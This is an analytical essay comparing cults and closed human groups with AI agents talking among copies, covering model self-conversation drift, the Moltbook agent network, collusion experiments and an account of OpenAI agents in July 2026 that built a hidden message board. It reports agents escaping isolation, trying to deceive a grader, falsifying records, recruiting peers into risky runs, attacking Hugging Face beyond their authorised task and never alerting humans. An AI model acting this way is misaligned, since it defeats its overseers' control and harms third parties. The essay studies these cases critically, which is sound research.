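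One man's recovery is weak evidence, and Benton House set out to recruit talented people. The differences between Leverage's teams are more informative, because the teams belonged to the same organisation and used the same theory. Leverage was also reluctant to fire people and moved those who did not fit from team to team, so not all members had chosen their team. Even so, the steadier researchers may have ended up in the practical teams.

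The explanations also overlap. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group, depending partly on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Someone without savings or a welcoming family finds it much harder to leave the group, or even a ten-hour conversation about her character, than someone with both, so she hears more of the group's arguments and is less free to reject them.

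Believing the stakes were high made ordinary failings harder to bear. Someone who believes her procrastination is helping to end the world will try almost anything to cure it, including letting friends examine her mind for years. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said such beliefs make small things seem very big, and big things seem about the same size as small ones. He thought members of the group could treat a gunfight with the police as no more unusual than an argument about the dishes.

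Some of the changes outlasted membership. In one former Black Lotus member's view, Dill's teaching that everyone is selfish and deceitful did the most harm, more than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. The member took a long time to trust other people again. Another member had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days, managed a team of about a dozen people, and discovered that he was good at it.

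## Language models left to talk with copies of themselves

The researchers at Leverage shared a theory, but they had grown up in different families and read different books. Two copies of a language model have had the same training, so neither can add much that the other lacks. If like-minded people become more extreme by talking to one another, one might expect copies of a model to become even more extreme, and to do so faster.

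In 2025 the AI company Anthropic connected two instances of its model Claude Opus 4 and let them talk freely, with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic described the results in the model's system card, a public report on the model's testing and behavior. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved into spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached the subject of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost blank messages. The ideas mostly resembled those of Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, and the copies rarely mentioned gods or spirits.

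Anthropic counted the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95%. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

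The same thing happened in some conversations that began with a task. In automated safety tests that assigned Claude particular jobs or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of the interactions reached the blissful state within 50 turns. Drift can lead a model away from a bad aim as well as a good one. In one interaction, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a covert network with darknet nodes and untraceable payments, and ended by writing short verses about a gateless gate.

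When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not yet started sending emoji or fallen silent. The 30-turn format therefore contributed to the result by keeping the copies talking long after they would have stopped.

Anthropic also showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4 and asked for its reaction. It expressed surprise and wonder, and supported continuing such conversations. It had read the conversations without taking part in them, so its approval probably came from its training rather than from thirty turns of persuasion. However, a model's account of its own preferences is weak evidence, especially when the model tends to be enthusiastic about most things.

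### A small push on every turn

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares these conversations to asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the copy, and so on. Each copy differs slightly from the one before. In the examples he discusses, after hundreds of copies the people in the picture have become grotesque caricatures of black people, whatever they looked like at the start. Alexander suspects that the system has a bias towards adding diversity that is too slight to notice in one image but builds up over many copies.

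He thinks something similar happens in conversation. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and the character that best fitted this description was "kind of a hippie". This tendency is slight and barely shows when someone asks Claude about flatworm genetics. But when two copies talk without a task, each picks up the other's tendency and adds its own.

A toy calculation shows how much correction from an outside partner matters. The tone of a conversation is scored from 0 (businesslike) to 100 (ecstatic), and each message from a language model matches the tone of the previous one and adds 3 points. Starting from 0, two copies of the model reach 90 after thirty messages. If a person replaces one copy and each of their messages halves the score, the remaining copy still has the same bias but never gets above 6, because at that level the person takes off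 3 points and the copy adds them back.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about their work at Anthropic, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish broadly accept Alexander's explanation. Bowman says that two copies left to discuss almost any subject reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move toward bliss. But the longest conversations grow calm, with many empty messages and perhaps a single candle emoji, whereas a constant push in one direction should make them more and more ecstatic.

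Fish was also surprised that one theme dominated so consistently, since Claude has many slight tendencies that could have built up. Bowman had tried to steer some conversations towards the prophecies of doom that other people's experiments had produced, and got almost none. Amplification explains well why these conversations end somewhere extreme, but is less useful for predicting where they will end. Fish says the causes are still very uncertain.

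### Later models ended up somewhere else

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, compared several models. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, with opening instructions similar to those used in 2025. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onwards.

| Model | Most common subject | A frequent ending |
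|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Celebratory, cosmic affirmations (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, thanked each other and agreed to stop, and then one of them sent a turtle.

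Isolation therefore affects models differently depending on their training, which changes from one version to the next. Anthropic does not explain why the blissful ending disappeared. But all the models tended to lose direction without an outside goal. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, but they dropped it within a few turns and later started repeating themselves or tried to end the conversation.

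These conversations are weak evidence of value capture. A model that sends emoji to its copy has stopped doing anything useful, but nobody has shown that its values have changed. Anthropic is unsure whether models differ in personality or only in habits of style. A better test would interrupt the copies at the thirtieth turn with a request for help and compare the answer with one from a fresh instance.

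### Moltbook and its lobster religion

Researchers could study larger groups of agents from early 2026, when Moltbook opened. Moltbook is a social network laid out like Reddit, but only AI agents take part, and people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote in topic forums called "submolts".

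One agent on Moltbook invented a religion called Crustafarianism. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent set up a forum and wrote doctrines and scriptures. Other agents announced that they had just joined, drafted their own doctrines and defended the religion with philosophical arguments. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that organised religion emerged on the site within three to five days, along with forms of government and economic life.

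Wang and colleagues call Crustafarianism a "consensus hallucination", in which agents confirm one another's fiction until the group loses contact with reality. But agents that were only playing along would have written the same posts. The recruits to Heaven's Gate gave up their homes and families, which is good evidence that they meant what they said, whereas an agent gives up nothing by posting that it has joined a lobster religion. To show that an agent had changed, researchers would need to find it acting on the religion in an unrelated task.

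The agents also interacted less than the amount of writing suggests. Over nine days, Zhang and colleagues collected 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents, and judged 88.8% of the comments shallow. Agents rarely responded to those that had responded to them (reciprocity was 4.1%), and the agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted least. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that short chains of contacts connect the agents, as they do in human networks, but suggests that the site may be only a thin imitation of human conversation. It leaves open the possibility that agents have social behaviour quite unlike ours.

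*Form Without Function* (2026) attributes much of the agents' activity to their instructions. When the instructions changed, so did the amount of posting, commenting, upvoting and spam. Strict limits changed behaviour overnight, but agents largely ignored gentler advice. Their flattering tone, similar vocabulary and nearly interchangeable identities stayed the same, which suggests that these came from the underlying models. The agents also hardly ever argued with one another. On this account, what looked like a culture came mainly from written instructions and shared training. The person running an agent may also tell it what to post, so an idea that seems spontaneous could be theirs.

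The evidence is mixed. *MoltNet* (2026) follows 148,000 agents for a month and finds that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. It too finds little real dialogue. The studies are compatible, because an agent can learn which style earns votes without talking to the agents it copies. Moltbook still lacked the close personal ties that did so much to change members' values in the human groups.

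### Alarming posts

Wang and colleagues offer several other episodes from Moltbook as evidence that agents become unsafe when left alone. The most serious is a thread on destroying human civilisation, in which some agents treated the subject as a hypothetical exercise and added details to the plan. This matters because agents would normally refuse the same request from a human user. But Wang and colleagues hand-picked these episodes. Across the whole site, Zhang and colleagues found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment.

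Some of the other episodes have more ordinary explanations. In one, an agent posted what appeared to be an API key, a kind of password for a paid computing service. Others sensibly warned readers not to use it and recommended replacing it immediately. Wang and colleagues call this a collusion attack because the replies also joined in the joke. In another, a user called on AI systems to overthrow humanity, and a bot answered several times with the same compliment about "insightful architecture". A badly designed bot with one stock reply would do the same, though Wang and colleagues read this as language collapsing in a closed society.

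Moltbook was not a closed society, because people wrote the agents' instructions and could change them, as the platform's overnight changes show. Observing it therefore cannot test a theory about agents that receive no outside correction.

### An argument that isolated agents cannot stay safe

Wang and colleagues' theory is more ambitious than their reading of Moltbook. They argue that a society of agents can do any two of these things, but never all three: continually improve itself, remain completely isolated and stay reliably safe.

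In the thought experiment, a group of agents retrains itself in rounds. Θₜ (theta) stands for the weights of all the agents at round t. The agents write texts, may discard those that don't meet their own standards, and train on the rest, which gives them new weights, Θₜ₊₁. The symbol π* (pi star) stands for human standards of safety, expressed as the probability that a perfectly safe system would give to each possible text. Nobody can write π* down, but the argument needs it only as a concept.

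The agents are isolated if

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ).

If you know the agents' current weights, learning what humans value would not help you predict the agents' next weights. Human values can still influence the agents, but only through what the agents absorbed before they were isolated.

From this condition it follows that

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing a message cannot add information about its source. A round of isolated retraining therefore cannot increase the information about human values in the agents' weights.

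Suppose that humans were equally likely to value A or B, and that training has taught the agents which. The agents then hold one bit of information about human values. If each round of retraining has a 10% chance of switching their answer, they hold about 0.53 bits after one round and 0.32 after two. They cannot recover the lost information by debating, because nothing inside the group records the original answer.

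However, if retraining copies the answer perfectly, the agents keep the whole bit forever. The inequality allows this because its sign is "less than or equal to". It proves that isolated agents cannot recover lost information, but not that they must lose any. Similarly, after years in a closed party, Lalich could still judge it by the value that had led her to join.

Isolated agents must preserve information about human values to keep following them, but preserving it is not enough. Agents that always swapped A and B each round would lose no information, because anyone who counted the rounds could work out the original answer, but they would act on the wrong value half the time. Similarly, a swindler may understand his victim's wishes perfectly and still act against them.

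### Why the agents might lose information anyway

Wang and colleagues move from "cannot recover" to "will decline" by adding assumptions about how the agents retrain. The most convincing is that the agents train on a limited sample of their own writing. If a certain kind of text makes up a share p of what they write, the probability that a sample of N texts contains none of it is (1 − p)ᴺ. A response that appears once in a thousand texts will be missing from about 37% of samples of 1,000 texts, but from only about one in 22,000 samples of 10,000 texts.

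In the simplest kind of retraining, agents reproduce exactly the proportions of responses in their sample, so a response that drops out of the sample once never comes back. Over many rounds, rare responses vanish by chance, as rare surnames die out in a small village. A safe response to a rare emergency could disappear this way.

Real models also generalise. A model that practises refusing to help poisoners may remain likely to refuse bomb-makers, even if no bomb-maker appears in the sample. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues assume that a response's expected probability falls by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder, but they assume this only when the sample contains neither the response nor anything sufficiently similar. This is plausible, but they do not prove it.

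Their theorem also assumes that some important safe behaviour has already become so rare that samples often miss it. They do not show that every isolated society must reach that point. They formally conclude that such a society "typically" moves away from safety, which is weaker than the "impossible" in their abstract or the "always" in their title.

The agents could also protect themselves. In the mathematical model, they can choose which of their own texts to train on, so they could practise the rules they seldom need. They could also keep a frozen copy of their original weights and compare themselves with it. Wang and colleagues recommend regular checks against the original model, and returning to an earlier version if the agents drift too far. A frozen copy brings in nothing from outside, so a group that used one could remain isolated by their definition and still preserve what it knew.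 However, relying on the copy would limit how far the group could change, and would not correct mistakes from the original training.

Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy, or disorder, of a closed physical system tends to increase. The comparison adds little. They define safety as low entropy, but they also count endless repetition, which has very low entropy, as a failure. One of their remedies removes texts to reduce entropy, but another increases entropy by making the agents' writing more random.

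### Twenty rounds of retraining

Wang and colleagues then tested two small groups of agents built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. In the first group, one agent wrote questions for another to solve, and each used the other's results to update its weights. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored a summary in a shared memory for later rounds. Both groups ran for 20 rounds.

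After each round, the researchers tried to make the agents answer 50 harmful requests, using an automated method that searches for text likely to overcome a refusal. They rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). In the group that retrained its weights, the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the attacks succeeded more often. These agents also did worse on a test of 817 questions about common falsehoods. The group with a shared memory became vulnerable to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply, perhaps because errors in the summaries passed from round to round.

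The decline is evidence that self-training can weaken a model's safeguards, but it was modest, and the model already gave fairly harmful answers under attack at the start. Both groups were isolated, so comparing them cannot show that isolation caused the decline. Training on a narrow task might have had the same effect even with people supervising every round. Adding a third group that received occasional human correction would have tested the theory much better.

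### Copies that learned to collude

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied how a forbidden strategy spreads when agents can see that it works for others. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B played three rounds of an investment game. In each round, they chose whether to "collude" by putting their money into a common pool. If enough agents did so, the money grew by 20%. If too few did, those who had invested lost 20% and the others kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcome.

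The researchers had first trained some versions of the model not to collude. When only four investors were needed to succeed, the model without this training colluded 76.8% of the time. Training on pairs of good and bad answers reduced this to 57.1%, and training that rewarded good answers reduced it to 35.7%. But collusion rose again over the three rounds. In one game among agents trained with rewards, five of the eight invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents that had been cautious at first cited the five investors as a reason to join.

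When collusion needed six or eight investors to succeed, early attempts usually failed and the rate of collusion often fell almost to zero. Agents copied whatever seemed to work, so imitation could restore the trained behaviour as well as undermine it. The number of agents that had to cooperate mattered much more than the size of the reward.

"Collusion" is a misleading name for what the agents did, because their investments benefited the whole group. The example instructions that Han and colleagues print don't mention colluding. They tell each agent to make as much money as it can, and when enough agents invest, everyone's money grows, including that of agents that didn't invest. An agent that expected five others to invest would have gained just as much by doing nothing. The three that held back in the first round may have joined to make sure the pool succeeded, or simply because the others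 had. Han and colleagues have good evidence that a few rounds of example can override a trained preference, but little evidence that the agents came to value anything different, since a changed belief about what the others would do could explain much of the result.

A second experiment gave eight agents opposing roles. In one scenario, some spoke for nightclub owners who wanted a higher noise limit, and the others spoke for residents who wanted a lower one. Over six rounds, agents proposed limits, scored each other's proposals and explained their scores. Agents abandoned their roles much more often when the split was seven to one than when the sides were nearly equal. The lone agent was especially easy to sway, as Asch's subjects were when they had no partner. A version of the model that the researchers had trained to keep to its role stayed fairly steady throughout, so group pressure does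 not always override training.

An agent can drift even when it works alone. Han and colleagues let models choose between solving problems with a programming tool, which used more resources, and reasoning without it. They had trained one version to use the tool. It did so on 57.3% of hard problems at first, but on only 17.2% after practising on a series of easy problems that it could solve without the tool. The practice had taught it to skip the tool even when it needed it, and its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, below that of the version that had not been trained to use the tool.

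### After the context is cleared

Han and colleagues did not change any weights during these games. The agents drifted because their prompts included a record of earlier rounds, and without it they would presumably return to their trained behaviour. Claude Opus 4's conversations did not change its weights either, so however blissful they became, the next user got the ordinary model. People cannot erase the effects of an experience this way, which is one reason Dr. Vincent was still confused when he reached Hong Kong.

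Wang and colleagues' information argument is about drift in the weights, which clearing the context does not undo. Their shared-memory experiment is an intermediate case. Deleting the summaries should undo much of the effect, but until someone does, every new round starts from the group's earlier conclusions. Old posts on Moltbook can work the same way, since an agent with an empty context can read the scriptures of Crustafarianism on its first day. Any group of agents that keeps a lasting record, such as the message board OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, can pass on its habits to agents that took no part in forming them.

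Drift in a conversation can also change a model's weights if a developer later trains the model on the transcript. This can happen by accident, because people publish strange conversations and developers train models on large amounts of public text. Bowman thinks descriptions of Claude behaving badly help produce such behaviour in later models. However, spiritual bliss disappeared despite the many articles about it in 2025, which by that reasoning should have made it more common. This may be because the next models' training text was collected too early to include much of the discussion, or because the rest of their training outweighed it.

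## OpenAI's agents and their shared message board in July 2026

Agents found little to do on Moltbook, which people had built for them. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI built their own message board, although the company had meant each of them to work alone. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and made rules for one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

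The fullest account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them safe. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Transcripts preserve what an agent wrote at the moment it decided, whereas most of what we know about people in closed groups comes from their memories. However, a model may also act for reasons it does not write down.

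### Impossible tasks and a first message

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer or used up its limited computing budget. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the required way. They had not intended this, and nobody told the agents. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat. They got past their isolation and tried to deceive the program they expected to grade them.

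On the evening of 8 July, one agent decided after hours of work that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in a shared system, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. New arrivals were often excited, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

The agent that started the larger board did not realise it had done so. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, which was partly true, since other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Jim Jones and Asahara set out to gather followers, but nobody did so here.

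According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note for any other agent that might have it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI replaced the shared system with an empty one. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had built a new board.

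### Roles, rules and a shared vocabulary

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Many of those agents passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

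It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Its role was closer to a project manager's than to a guru's. Agents took work from it, but in the reasoning that the investigators quote, no agent credits it with the kind of special insight that Aum's disciples saw in Asahara.

The agents also developed rules for sharing things that only one of them could safely change. An "owner" was responsible for an item, and agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, only agent B was allowed to change a certain file. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later came back and thanked D. Other agents followed the rules less carefully. One made a risky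 proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead.

Some customs spread by imitation. One agent set up a mailbox for itself on 9 July, but it never received a message. Some hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, and others copied it. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages with a code that proved who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted signatures that day. One agent that received a signed message seems to have acted on it without checking the signature.

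The agents called one another "peers" and the whole group "the collective". Their most important word was "poisoned", which described an agent that had first seen its answer by an improper route. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought the grader would read each transcript and fail any poisoned agent, so these agents expected to fail whatever they did next.

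This belief was false. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed on the first night by handing in the answers they had. Most of the agents' later work, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, went into trying to get round this nonexistent check. One sentence from someone at OpenAI would have corrected the mistake, though the agents would also have learned from it that simple cheating was enough.

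The agents did correct some errors themselves. Their working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent announced when the next wave of restarts would come. When it did not come, other agents quickly pointed this out. The belief about the grader was harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and so could not report its mark.

### Recruits for risky experiments

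To learn more, the group needed some agents to try things that might ruin their own runs. The coordinator told some agents with large budgets to act as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly spent and persuaded them to take part.

In an early case, one agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash it. The second agent agreed and announced that it would report the result. It never did, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents became increasingly concerned, then warned everyone not to repeat the test. They were more cautious for a time, but the recruiting continued.

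Recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and so had no score to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have decided to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

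The recruiter's appeal to an earlier promise is a small case of escalating commitment. The word "poisoned" also made agreeing seem like a smaller loss. One agent, which still had a very large budget, worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. Other agents told it to sacrifice its final submission at once. It eventually agreed because it thought its own prospects might already be "near zero". If it had known how OpenAI graded the test, it would have had good prospects and no reason to take part.

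Not every agent gave way. Agent 49903 had invented one kind of risky experiment, which several others then tried. When its own turn came, it estimated that the risk of failing its task outweighed the value of anything the others would learn, and it called off the experiment minutes before submitting.

These agents gave up a chance of passing a test. They had no families or homes to lose, and nobody knows whether the end of a run matters to an agent. One recruiter asked an agent whether it accepted "permadeath", a term from computer games, but agents may have picked up such language from human writing.

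### How quickly agents joined the attack

Early on 11 July, an agent called 38148c found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, where it and other agents hoped to find details of how the grader worked. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack.

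The 90% rate among the 533 agents is not directly comparable with the Unification Church's much lower rate among its workshop guests, because the agents were already members of the group and most had come to the board looking for a way to cheat. A fairer comparison would start with everyone who might have joined. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board. If the impossible tasks were spread evenly, at least 6,000 agents had one, so most of those did not use the board either. Many probably never found it, or ran out of budget first.

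Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Another 'reason', given by 25 agents, was an assignment from another agent or an agreed division of labour. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective.

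Wijk and colleagues say elsewhere in their report that agents joined because they thought the board's research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. The count gives much less weight to helping peers. They did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and an agent may take helping others for granted without writing it down. But this evidence suggests that most agents joined mainly because they still wanted to pass the test.

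### What the agents wrote about right and wrong

Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the test program, and another asked itself whether its actions were ethical. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

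The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and decided to keep away. The investigators do not mention it objecting on the board, so the other agents may never have had an ally like the one who made Asch's subjects much less likely to conform. A second agent realised it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen access for other things.

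The board's own rules also stopped at least one plan. An agent had found a way to send email from someone else's account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears, from its name, to have been 38148c, which had opened the way into Hugging Face. It could evidently still tell right from wrong in some cases, even though it had been willing to break into a company.

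No agent told a human what was happening. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. The reasons agents gave were that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to report to. The second reason is weak, because by then agents on the board could reach the open internet, and none of them looked for a way to report. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

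Outside correction came late and had little effect on the agents' reasoning. In the early hours of 12 July many of them stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. One of these guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July.

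### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They give a formal start date of 26 June, but virtually all their data came from 7 July or later. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the messages about the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, which let them trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. Their account of who said what to whom is therefore probably close to complete for that week.

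OpenAI had the right to remove anything not already public. It also limited verbatim reasoning to thirty excerpts, so the investigators paraphrased much of the agents' reasoning. Readers cannot check these paraphrases against OpenAI's own account, which has almost no verbatim reasoning, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

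The investigators had 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Relying on Sol probably makes the agents look somewhat better organised and better intentioned than they were. The counts of motives and moral doubts are more likely to be distorted in this way than the counts of messages.

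At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents falsified while practising ways to fool the grader. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they would have missed a really good forgery. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they thought the grader would not see it, so the reasoning is more trustworthy than the record of their actions.

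The agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions from Wijk and colleagues' investigation: how training had produced this conduct, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Whether the board changed what the agents wanted

Some of the evidence looks like value capture. Agents arrived with their own tasks, and within days some were giving up their chance of completing them because the collective asked them to. A few also came to judge their actions by the board's rules. One agent that had obtained access to another company's computing service reasoned that it was free to look around because nobody had posted a HOLD and the board's rules did not forbid using such access outside Hugging Face. It still considered whether it had permission but let the group decide what counted as permission,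 which would be application capture in Nguyen's sense.

The other reading is that the board gave the agents a new way to act on tendencies they already had. They were trying to cheat before they found one another. They helped strangers from the first evening, before anyone had pressured them, and the investigators saw no sign of agents using the others' work without contributing. One reasoned that it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself when other agents had deadlines too. Many joined the attack soon after reaching the board, which left little time for gradual persuasion. They could also have left without penalty, as the agent that declined did.

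OpenAI's account of the main model supports this reading. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of its training took place while the earlier message board existed. If agents that used that board got better results, training would have strengthened the habit in the model's weights. The value drift would then have happened before July, and the new board would only have revealed it. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that training had this effect. But OpenAI had wiped the earlier board, so the July agents can't have learned the habit by reading it.

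Sol accounted for most of the other attackers, and the two models may have differed in how readily they joined. A search for transcripts that mentioned the board found 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, then roughly 35 of the 122 joined (29%), compared with about 665 of the 1,074 (62%). Both models had read the same board, so this rough comparison would suggest that their training made the difference. But the copies of Sol may have arrived at different times or had smaller budgets, which could also explain it.

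An agent could make even these sacrifices without acquiring new values. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing if it carries on, and that its experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents. By running the experiment, it would give up 0.02 of an expected pass and add 300 × 0.01 = 3 expected passes among the others. It should volunteer if it cares about another agent's result at least 0.02/3, or 1/150, as much as its own. A slight inclination to be helpful would be enough, because a false belief made the agent's own prospects look so poor.

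A researcher at OpenAI gave the investigators another possible explanation. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have mistaken assignments on the board for legitimate instructions. This fits the statement "We should obey collective", but it fits less well with the many agents that wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

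On the whole, existing tendencies explain the rush to join better than capture does. Most of these agents never redefined what they were doing as right, unlike Aum's disciples, who had learned to see killing as compassion. Imitation probably contributed too, as it did in Han and colleagues' investment game. Capture is a more serious possibility for the agents that spent days on the board and used its rules to decide what they were allowed to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which is true whether existing tendencies or capture explains them.

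Experiments could separate the two.

| Test | If the board captured agents' values | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Give fresh copies an impossible task and a chance to help another agent at their own expense, with no board | Few help | Many help |
| Tell a poisoned agent that nobody will check how it got its answer | It still gives up its run for the collective | It submits the answer |
| Compare the risks that the same agents take for others after an hour and after two days on the board | They take more | They take about as many |
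| Give an agent with days on the board an unrelated task, leaving its context intact | It still puts the collective first | It acts like a fresh copy |

The existing transcripts might be enough for the third test if researchers account for shrinking budgets, since agents with little left to lose take more risks anyway. Outside researchers could try the other tests on Sol, which is publicly available, but not on the model that did most of the attacking, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use that model either.

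## Whether an AGI reasoning alone or among copies would lose its values

OpenAI's agents spent less than a week on their message board, and OpenAI could switch them off. A future AGI might reason for much longer, remember its conclusions and hear from people only occasionally. One argument holds that it would then lose the values it started with:

1. A mind's values stay in place only if it has occasional contact with others who are independent of it.
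2. An AGI that learns continually may have very little contact of this kind.
3. Its own reasoning can lead it to ideas and situations unlike any in its training, where its values may no longer guide it as its makers intended.
4. Copies of the AGI tend to repeat its errors, so talking to them is no substitute for talking to others.
5. The AGI will therefore probably lose its original values, perhaps without noticing.

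The argument depends most on its first premise, that an AGI's values need outside contact. If they didn't, an AGI could think alone for centuries and still want what it wanted at the start. Wang and colleagues' theorem proves only that isolated agents cannot recover information they have lost, so it doesn't establish this premise.

### Rewards from sympathy and approval

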